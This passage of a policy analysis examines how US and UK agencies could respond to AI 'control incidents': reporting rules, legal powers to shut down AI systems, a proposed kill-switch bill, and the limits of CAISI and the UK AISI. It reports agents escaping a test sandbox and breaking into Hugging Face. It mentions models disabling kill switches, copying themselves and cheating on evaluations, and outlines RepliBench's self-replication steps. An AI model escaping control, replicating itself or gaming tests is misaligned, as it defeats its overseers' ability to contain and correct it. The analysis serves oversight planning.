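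Outside proposals have gone further. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, used the Hugging Face case to argue for better information-sharing requirements. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) had already described a stricter system, in which a developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident so that the agency could coordinate an emergency containment response if needed. The agency would also have the authority to obtain information for its investigation and to demand security improvements from other developers. Under this rule, OpenAI would have reported the Medicare incident in August instead of September, but not in June, because it didn't yet know there was anything to report.

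### Shared work or one accountable lead

The administration's approach is to extend the existing doctrine and coordinate the departments, and there is a reasonable case for it. The necessary skills and powers are spread across agencies. CAISI knows the models, although it lost standing within the administration during 2026, CISA knows the victims, and the FBI can seek a warrant. A single lead would have to borrow most of what it needed. Using the same agencies for hacks and control incidents also means that nobody has to decide at the start which kind of event it is. The departments have shown that they can work together on paper, agreeing on definitions and ten practices less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which is quick for three departments.

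Writing guidance, however, is not done under time pressure. Frank Cilluffo and Nick Sellers, who work on the security of critical infrastructure at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, argue that warnings accomplish little unless someone has the authority, resources and responsibility to act on them. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) calls for rapid reporting of serious incidents, preservation of evidence, and designated authorities that can require limits on a system or temporarily suspend work on it. Cilluffo and Sellers care less about who gets the job, and would accept a czar, an AI Force, existing agencies or some mixture, provided that the objectives, powers and accountability were clear.

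That view is right about powers but a little too vague about which authorities are responsible. Cilluffo and Sellers would have companies report to "appropriate government authorities", but the difficulty in the Medicare case was that nobody had worked out in advance which authorities were appropriate.

Members of Congress have pressed the administration as well, though mostly about prevention. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set new safety standards and to have federal agencies test models more rigorously for security threats and for the ability to evade sandboxes (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). In testimony to two House subcommittees, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, asked for leadership from Congress itself to "shore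 up our institutions" (Leiserson, 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). The critics agree that the present arrangement is too weak, but they have not agreed on a single agency.

The critics have the stronger argument, mainly because some decisions can't wait for a meeting. If the FBI wants to preserve evidence and CISA wants to remove the agent, coordination only helps if one of them can eventually overrule the other. The disagreement inside the White House that Gold reported in August gives little reason to think coordination would have gone smoothly.

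Agencies can share the work and still have a named lead for each part, as they do under PPD-41. A president could add a fourth line of effort for the AI system itself, with a named agency to diagnose the fault and get the system contained at its source. The president could also let that agency receive reports of incidents too small to count as significant. Neither change would need an act of Congress. But a directive can only distribute powers that agencies already have, so the new lead would need some other law to compel a developer that refused to switch an agent off.

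## Which US bodies can legally order an AI system to be stopped?

No federal law clearly lets an agency shut down a private company's AI system for being out of control. Several agencies have powers they could stretch to do it, and the Commerce Department has come closest. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models, and within hours nobody could use them. But Commerce was worried about what people might do with the models, and the same order would have done much less to stop an agent that was out of control on its developer's own machines.

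The table lists the main powers. Sector regulators have others, such as recalls and permit suspensions, in their own industries.

| Power | Who holds it | What it was written for | Speed | Reach in a control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (50 U.S.C. §§ 4801–4852) | Commerce Department | Keeping sensitive technology from foreign adversaries | Hours | Foreigners' access to a model, and records about exports |
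| Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4501 onwards) | The president, who delegates it | Making industry supply national defence | Probably days to months | Developers' records; perhaps cloud capacity |
| Emergency economic powers (50 U.S.C. §§ 1701–1708) | The president, mostly through the Treasury | Sanctions against foreign threats | Hours, after an emergency declaration | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest |
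| Emergency communications powers (47 U.S.C. § 606) | The president | Control of radio and wires in war or emergency | Hours, after a proclamation | Perhaps network connections |
| Warrants and court orders (18 U.S.C. §§ 1030 and 2703; Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41) | Courts, usually at the Justice Department's request | Investigating crime | Hours to days | Developers' logs, cloud records and some machines |
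| CISA's directives (44 U.S.C. § 3553) | Homeland Security, through CISA | Protecting civilian agencies' systems | Hours to days | The government's own use of a model |

### The order to Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wherever they were. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality.

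The dispute was over a jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated one that could help make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, that the minor flaws it had seen the technique find were already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. Both accounts describe a risk of people misusing a model, and neither side suggested that a model had acted without instructions.

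On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and the models were available again on 1 July.

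The department could move this fast because almost nobody else had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. When a committee member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was a job for CAISI, which is also part of Commerce. Commerce therefore has both a centre that tests frontier models and a power it has used to get one withdrawn. No other department seems to have both.

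A mistaken order would also cause harm quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that had built the models into their software to expect interruptions, even if all their staff were American. Withdrawing a model from every customer because one agent was misbehaving would disrupt many people who had no connection to that agent.

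### Whether the order was legal

The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. These "is-informed" letters are normally much narrower than this one, which applied to every foreigner in the world. Commerce has regularly used them to restrict semiconductor exports to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

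It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and the law firm Mayer Brown noted that Commerce still had those opinions on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

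Rozenshtein nonetheless found the legal framework plausible on its face. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answers might be covered if they helped somebody build a cyberweapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objected that the letter restricted the models themselves and identified no such answers. The objection seems right, because a theory about dangerous answers would support blocking those answers. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

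No court has decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The order worked anyway, because Anthropic obeyed first and objected afterwards. Other developers noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It delayed the wider launch until officials approved it in July. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published its "voluntary framework" for new models, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether developers could still share them with foreign governments. The uncertainty about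 sharing could matter in an emergency if the British institute needed access to a model to help diagnose a fault.

Conner argues more fully in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Congress never authorised a licensing system, but that a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat a request as an instruction. Kessler came close to confirming this when he told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to use against those that ignored the voluntary process.

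This kind of leverage has some value for an incident responder, because a phone call from Commerce would probably get a large American developer to pause a model today, whatever the statute allows. But it depends on the company wanting to stay on good terms with the administration. It is also open to abuse. Conner worried that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the letter came, so people were bound to suspect a grudge, and an emergency power works better when the company receiving an order has no reason to doubt the motive.

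### What an export order would do about a loose agent

If Commerce had sent OpenAI the same letter on 8 July, when the agents that later broke into Hugging Face were getting onto the internet, American employees could still have left the agents running without breaking any export rule. A licence requirement does not oblige anyone to keep the logs either. The research model had no customers to cut off, but the letter would have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from using it, and some of them might have been needed to work out what was happening. Rozenshtein saw the same risk at Anthropic, where a control on the weights could have shut out researchers needed to fix the flaw.

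If an agent copied its weights to a server abroad, that would look much more like an export, because the weights are the technology itself. But the developer would not control the copy, so an order to the developer would achieve little. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) makes a similar point about weights that a company publishes deliberately.

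The government can therefore use export controls to withdraw a commercial model from the public quickly, but they are poorly suited to stopping a system already running where it shouldn't be, which is the usual problem in a control incident.

### Emergency powers meant for wars and foreign threats

The best-known provision of the Defense Production Act of 1950, 50 U.S.C. § 4511, lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. This is mainly a power to make companies produce things. A president might use it to get computing capacity or specialist staff for a response, but using it to switch off a model would require arguing that the power to allocate a data centre includes the power to forbid its current use. That argument would be new, and a developer could contest it.

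The Defense Production Act is more promising for gathering evidence. Section 4555 lets the government demand records and testimony and carry out inspections. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the act to require reports from developers of the most powerful models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the reporting. That would be far too slow for an incident in progress, but a standing rule could be ready beforehand. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

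Orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, can take effect overnight. But the act requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and it covers only transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A fault in an American company's model, running on American machines, meets neither condition. Harvard Law Review considered the act an even weaker basis than export control for the June order, partly because it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers. The Treasury already uses the act to restrict some cloud services to Russia, however, so it might be able to forbid American firms from supplying a foreign host that refused to remove a runaway copy of a model.

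Section 706 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. § 606, is of limited use for stopping an AI system. The president can close radio stations in a national emergency, but can close wire facilities only after proclaiming a state or threat of war, and data centres mostly connect by cable. Even if the president made that proclamation and a court accepted that a data centre was a wire facility, the order would cut the connection but leave the agent running. It might also cut off the engineers trying to reach the agent and other customers in the same building.

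### Warrants, when nobody meant to commit a crime

Criminal procedure gives the government its strongest powers to obtain evidence. With a warrant, the FBI can search a developer's premises and copy its logs. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(f), the government can require a cloud provider to preserve the records it holds for 90 days while investigators seek a court order. This request doesn't need a judge's approval, and investigators can renew it once. Section 2713 extends the provider's duty to data that an American provider stores abroad. These powers are useful when an agent has spread to rented machines, because its traces might otherwise be lost when the rental ends.

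A warrant may be hard to get because it requires probable cause to believe that there is evidence of a crime. The main computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), punishes whoever "intentionally" gets into a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences cover damage caused recklessly or even by accident, but the access must still be intentional. Software cannot be a defendant, and to convict a company, prosecutors normally have to show that somebody acting for it had the required intent. As far as anyone has disclosed, no OpenAI employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

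A developer could still be prosecuted if its staff knew that an agent was inside somebody else's network and let it carry on, because a prosecutor could argue that the access had become intentional. Running a dangerous test carelessly is harder to fit into the statute, although carelessness is what an investigator would most want to examine. Other laws might allow victims to sue for negligence, but a lawsuit would be too slow to help in the first hours.

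The FBI's powers are strongest at the start, when a control incident looks like an ordinary break-in. Once Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its traces, a judge might well have approved a warrant for OpenAI's records. As it became clear that nobody had intended the intrusion, the grounds for further warrants would have weakened, just when investigators needed to know why the model had behaved that way. An agency that depended on criminal powers would also have an incentive to keep treating the developer as a suspect.

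A search warrant is also different from an order to stop, and the nearest precedents for using one against an AI system involve malicious software. In 2021 a federal court in Texas let the FBI delete hackers' remote-access tools from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange servers. Since 2016, Rule 41 has let one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers across five or more districts. The FBI could use the same approach to find and remove copies of a runaway agent in the United States, but it would need a suspected crime to investigate, and it would need foreign help to remove copies abroad.

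The All Writs Act, 28 U.S.C. § 1651, also lets judges order third parties to assist. The FBI tried to use it in 2016 to make Apple help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way in, so the limits of the power stayed unclear. A cloud company could similarly fight an order to shut down an AI system.

### CISA's directives

CISA can quickly issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies under 44 U.S.C. § 3553. When it learned in December 2020 that hackers had compromised SolarWinds network software, it ordered agencies to disconnect the affected products at once and report back by noon the next day. It could probably order agencies to stop using a faulty AI agent in the same way, including on systems that contractors run for them. This power does not cover defence and intelligence systems.

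CISA's authority to order systems disconnected doesn't cover private developers. If an AI agent at a federal civilian agency acted against instructions, CISA could get it disconnected there, but the developer could keep supplying the same model to everyone else. CISA's subpoena power under 6 U.S.C. § 659 only lets it identify the owners of vulnerable devices in critical infrastructure so that it can warn them. This would help some victims, but CISA couldn't use it to obtain a developer's logs.

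### Proposals for a purpose-built power

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in July. It would require large developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. After a serious incident, the Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA's director, could order a developer to restrict or stop a system. The secretary would first have to consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and CISA could inspect the result and subpoena documents. Defying an order could cost the developer $20 million a day. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The developer could later appeal to a federal court.

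This is a much better design than the June letter because it combines stopping a system with saving the evidence, and lets the company go to a judge. Yet it might not have applied to the Hugging Face incident. The bill excludes events during red-teaming "or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, but the text doesn't settle this. The drafters probably didn't intend to excuse OpenAI, because the text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

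The bill has other gaps. It covers developers that sell access to their systems, so it might not cover a research model that no customer could use. It gives companies 15 days to report, which is far too long if an agent is still running. It also creates no power over a cloud company that rents out the machines running a copy.

Semafor pointed out that models have already been caught trying to hide their motives, disable kill switches and copy themselves across the internet. That is a good reason to test shutdown methods in advance, but the government should still have the power to order a shutdown. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* noted that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. That worry is reasonable after the Anthropic episode, but the administration has already stopped a model without the safeguards the bill would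 add.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggested letting the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Under this plan, officials could also reverse a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), whereas the evaluator in a rival OpenAI plan could not block one. Both plans address whether a model is fit for release, so they would have been little help at OpenAI, where the agents were still being tested.

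Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development overall. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause.

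A power over training would cover models that have not been released, which makes this outline more relevant to control incidents than the June plan. The embedded evaluators might help even more. One at OpenAI might have seen the agents' messages to one another in May and alerted people outside the company. But the outline is mainly about prevention, and a government could adopt all five parts and still need someone with the authority to order a shutdown at any hour.

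Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that it can afford and smaller rivals cannot. This has some merit for audits and resident evaluators, whose costs weigh more heavily on a small firm, but it is much less persuasive against an emergency stop power, which costs a company little until its system escapes control. The Kill Switch Act would also exempt companies that earn less than $500 million a year from AI. Sacks himself had defended the June order, in which officials stopped one company's products under standards they never published.

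An order to stop an AI system could face a First Amendment objection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. A short-term order to stop a malfunctioning system should be easier to defend than a ban on publishing a model, particularly if a court can review it promptly. Conner similarly wants any temporary power to restrict models to come with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

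New federal AI regulation faces political obstacles. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. In September the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a poll of 24 American experts, who rated mandatory audits and government restrictions among the least promising measures and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely. The poll was taken in early 2025, before the incidents that prompted the current bills. Democrats, who are more willing to regulate, take control of Congress in January 2027, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out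 that any bill must still survive a presidential veto.

A narrow stop power may be more likely to become law than full licensing, because this administration has already shown that it wants to be able to withdraw a model quickly. A statute would give the administration firmer legal ground than the June letter did, but it would also bring in judges and reporting duties, which the administration has so far avoided and may resist.

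## Could an AI testing institute such as the US CAISI or the UK AISI lead?

Neither institute could lead the response to a control incident today, though each is probably the best body in its government for working out why an agent misbehaved. CAISI has about 30 staff, no permanent director and no power to make a company do anything. AISI is larger and better funded, but it is a research organisation inside a ministry, and British emergency planning puts other bodies in charge.

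### What CAISI has to work with

In August 2026, CAISI had roughly 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, according to Gold. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million. Either sum is very small for an agency leading the response. Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could owe twice CAISI's annual funding for defying a shutdown order for one day.

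CAISI's main asset is its agreements with developers. It signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and announced three more with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the first two were still in effect under updated terms. Meta is not among the five developers, although Gold counted its models among those that had recently broken into real systems.

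The new agreements cover testing models before release, assessing them afterwards and targeted research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). CAISI therefore sees some models before the public does, so its staff may already be familiar with a model when it misbehaves. But testing "before deployment" may not cover a model that a company never plans to deploy, such as the research model in the Hugging Face break-in.

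There is some evidence that CAISI's staff are good at this. In 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations. OpenAI's agents were apparently doing something similar when they searched Hugging Face for help with their tests.

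Control incidents are a small part of CAISI's work, though. Under the mission statement on NIST's website, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to compare American systems with foreign ones. Neither that statement nor the focus areas that NIST (2026) presented to its advisory committee in March included a duty to respond to incidents. The focus areas were mostly about spreading American AI, tracking competition with China and keeping AI secure. CAISI's latest draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Measuring uplift helps in assessing the risk of deliberate misuse, but it gives little evidence of what a model will do without being asked.

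CAISI is better equipped for diagnosis than for the other four response tasks. Its staff could read an agent's logs, compare the behaviour with earlier tests and judge whether a developer's explanation made sense. They could also help sort incoming reports and assist an investigation. But CAISI has no field staff to send to a hospital with a damaged records system, and it can contain an agent only by asking the developer to do it.

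### What CAISI cannot compel

The Commerce Department set up CAISI's predecessor by administrative decision in 2023, and no statute appears to establish CAISI itself. CAISI works under NIST's general authority to do research, develop measurements and help industry write voluntary standards (15 U.S.C. § 272), which doesn't include regulating anyone. If a developer refuses to hand over its logs, CAISI cannot subpoena them, fine the company or order it to keep the evidence. It also cannot order a shutdown. A different Commerce bureau administers the export controls that the department used in June.

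CAISI has some informal influence over developers. According to NIST, it has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of models that federal agencies might use. A company that wants federal customers therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with its evaluators. This might persuade a developer to respond to CAISI, but it would be weak leverage if the developer thought its logs could lead to lawsuits.

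OpenAI had signed one of the agreements, but CAISI had no visible part in the Hugging Face response. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, a White House official said that the president's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). CAISI may have helped in private, but nobody has said so.

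### How CAISI lost its standing in 2026

CAISI's leadership was unstable by then. ABC News reported that a new director had lasted only days in April. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026) reported the resignation in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director while keeping that job.

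The White House had also been restricting CAISI. According to Gold, it had CAISI delete the announcement of the three new agreements a few days after publishing it, on the grounds that it would conflict with an executive order President Trump planned to sign. In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August, Gold's sources said, CAISI had been told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings.

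The ban on meetings was the most serious of these for a possible lead agency. A lead spends much of an emergency in meetings with other departments, getting them to agree or deciding for them when they don't. However good its analysts were, CAISI could not have done this if it was barred from those meetings.

Some officials wanted to send model testing through the NSA instead. The NSA already worked with CAISI, but others in the administration told Gold that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Officials also suggested moving CAISI to another department or into the White House.

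### What has changed since August

CAISI has regained some of its role, but not its independence or a permanent leader.

On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage CAISI. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White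 House office. The plan seems to have gone ahead in some form.

Four days after the Reuters story, CAISI, the NSA and CISA released their joint practices for control incidents, so CAISI's drafting specialists, at least, must have been dealing with other agencies again by then. CAISI has also kept its part in the government's framework for testing models before release, according to Reuters, and there is no public sign that the NSA has taken over the testing.

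The restrictions on publishing have loosened unevenly. ABC News said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress asked in August why it had stopped releasing safety reports. But CAISI has posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and it published its draft on uplift on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. It seems to be withholding mainly its findings about American models. Other companies would want those findings after a control incident, because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have caused most of the known incidents.

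Critics of CAISI's move to the White House worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, ABC News reported. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both groups could be right. During an emergency, it helps if the people diagnosing the fault can reach the president's staff in minutes. But that closeness is a handicap later, when someone has to judge whether the developer was careless and whether the administration ignored a warning.

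The new arrangement also makes the chain of command less clear. CAISI now has an acting director with another full-time job, two White House officials who unofficially help manage it, and a commerce secretary who remains legally responsible for it. Clayton's Super Intelligence Force also coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. A developer with a runaway agent could reasonably call any of these people. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), when Amazon had concerns about safety issues at Anthropic, its point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing.

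### AISI is bigger, but it is also a research body

The British government founded AISI in 2023. Gold reports that it has roughly 90 staff, about three times as many as CAISI. ABC News put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI has around $80 million a year. Industry sources told Gold that AISI was widely seen as a global leader in AI testing, which they found ironic because most of the leading models come from American companies.

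AISI has done more than CAISI on loss of control, its name for situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself without permission. RepliBench breaks the problem into the steps an agent would need, such as renting computers, obtaining money, stealing its own weights and setting up copies that keep running. The best model at the time had at least some success in more than half of the 20 groups of tasks, but it struggled with identity checks and with making the copies last. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those scores are out of date, but the breakdown can still help a responder looking for a copied agent work out which step it has reached and what it will need next. AISI also studies "control", which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to get around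 its overseers.

None of this gives AISI operational duties. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has said from the start that it is not a regulator. Ministers said in 2024 that they would put it on a statutory footing, but Parliament does not appear to have passed a law to do so. Like CAISI, it relies on voluntary agreements for access to models. No published plan seems to require anyone to call AISI in an incident, or AISI to have someone available at night. Australia's AI Safety Institute was in much the same position during the Medicare case.

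AISI also depends on American goodwill. On its face, the June order on Anthropic's models shut out British government testers too. If the models had been misbehaving in British hospitals at the time, AISI might have needed the US government's permission to examine them.

### Who would lead in Britain

In Britain, the type of emergency mostly determines which ministry leads the response. That ministry, called the lead government department, plans beforehand and runs the national response. The health department leads on a pandemic, for example. When an emergency is too big for one department, the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the ministries, convenes ministers and officials in its briefing rooms for meetings known as COBR, or "Cobra". If it isn't obvious which department should lead, the Cabinet Office decides.

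These plans do not appear to have a separate entry for an AI system acting against instructions. The 2023 edition of the government's National Risk Register treated AI as a chronic, long-term risk, and such risks have no response team on standby. DSIT is the obvious choice to lead because it is responsible for AI policy and contains AISI, but it is mainly a policy and research ministry. If an AI agent disrupted hospitals, the health department would also need to be involved, because it knows the hospitals and already has emergency plans for them.

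The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has the most practice. It dealt with 429 incidents in the year to August 2025 and classed 204 of them as nationally significant. It sorts incidents into six categories. In the worst, ministers set the strategic direction through COBR while the NCSC coordinates the technical work. The NCSC has also run a service for people who find flaws in government websites, so OpenAI might well have sent its Medicare email there if the site had been British. NCSC staff would have fixed the server faster than Services Australia's staff, but it is harder to say whether they would have thought to ring AISI about the agent.

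As things stand, the lead in Britain would probably fall as follows.

| Where the incident happens | Likely lead | What AISI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a developer's own systems | DSIT, if anyone | Diagnosis, if the developer shares its evidence |
| On a third party's computers | The NCSC for the technical response, with the ministry for the victim's sector | An explanation of what the agent was trying to do |
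| In a regulated sector | The ministry for that sector, working with its regulator | Advice on whether the same model could fail elsewhere |
| On computers that no single party controls | The Cabinet Office through COBR, probably with DSIT as lead department | Advice on how the agent copies itself and what it needs to keep running |

AISI doesn't lead in any of these cases, but Britain is still somewhat better prepared than the United States because it usually names one department to lead and has a standing forum, COBR, for settling disputes between departments. But COBR can't make up for a lack of knowledge. If the first official to hear of an incident mistakes it for ordinary hacking, AISI staff may not join the discussions for days.

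Legal power is a weak point in Britain too. The NCSC can advise companies but cannot give them orders. The broadest power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows the government to make emergency regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including prohibiting specified activities and requisitioning property. The monarch makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them if arranging that would cause serious delay. The regulations could require a British data centre to disconnect a runaway agent and make refusal a crime.

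The Act allows such regulations only in an emergency, which it defines as a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a threat to security from war or terrorism. Damage to human welfare includes deaths and disruption to money, food, energy, communications, transport or health services. The regulations must be urgently needed, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No British government is known to have used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

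An agent shutting down hospital systems would probably meet the test. One that had stolen code from a single company would not, and neither would one misbehaving inside a laboratory. Emergency regulations also would not help much with a developer in California. The British government would have to ask the American government for help or hope that the company cooperated.

### The case for putting an institute in charge

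*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, recommends making CAISI the federal government's interagency lead for AI risks. It notes that knowledge of advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government is trying to catch up. It also recommends funding CAISI properly, making it the government's centre of technical expertise, and increasing the flow of information from developers.

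However, CNAS lists CAISI's lead role under "situational awareness", which means noticing and understanding risks, so it did not quite propose that CAISI should run emergencies. Its separate recommendations on incident response are to connect the agencies that would have to work together, update CISA's playbooks with help from AI companies, run exercises, and review incidents afterwards. CNAS does not specify who should command the response. This division is sensible, because the body that understands a danger best is often not the one that should manage the emergency.

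The argument from expertise is nevertheless stronger for control incidents than for most emergencies. Responders to an earthquake know what has happened, but responders to a control incident may not know whether an attacker is involved, whether the agent is still running, or whether the same model is about to do the same thing for many other customers. They need those answers to decide what to do first. At OpenAI in July, a lead agency that understood the agents' messages might have kept the tests stopped, but only if it had heard about the messages in time, and no American agency had a right to be told.

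The other main argument for a testing institute is its relationships with companies. Gold reported that much of the industry thinks CAISI should be the natural point of contact, and ABC News noted that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer's engineers would probably find it easier to talk to people who had tested their last three models than to an FBI agent. But companies have obvious reasons to prefer an agency that cannot punish them, so their support for CAISI is not entirely reassuring. Amazon's approach to the Treasury secretary also suggests that companies go to whoever they think has power when the stakes are high.

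### Working through the night

An incident can begin at any hour, and neither institute is known to run a round-the-clock operations centre. CAISI would struggle to create one. Staffing a single desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for leave and sickness. Two desks would take up a third of CAISI's staff, leaving fewer people to test models. AISI could staff two desks with about a ninth of its workforce, though researchers who joined to study AI may not want to work night shifts.

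An on-call rota would be much cheaper. An agency that already works through the night, such as CISA or the NCSC, could take the first report and call a specialist at the institute if an AI system seemed to be the source. This arrangement would need a short list of questions for the person answering the phone and an agreement that the specialist could look at the evidence immediately. It would largely answer this objection to involving the institutes, but another body would then be receiving the reports and running the first hours of the response, which is a large part of leading it.

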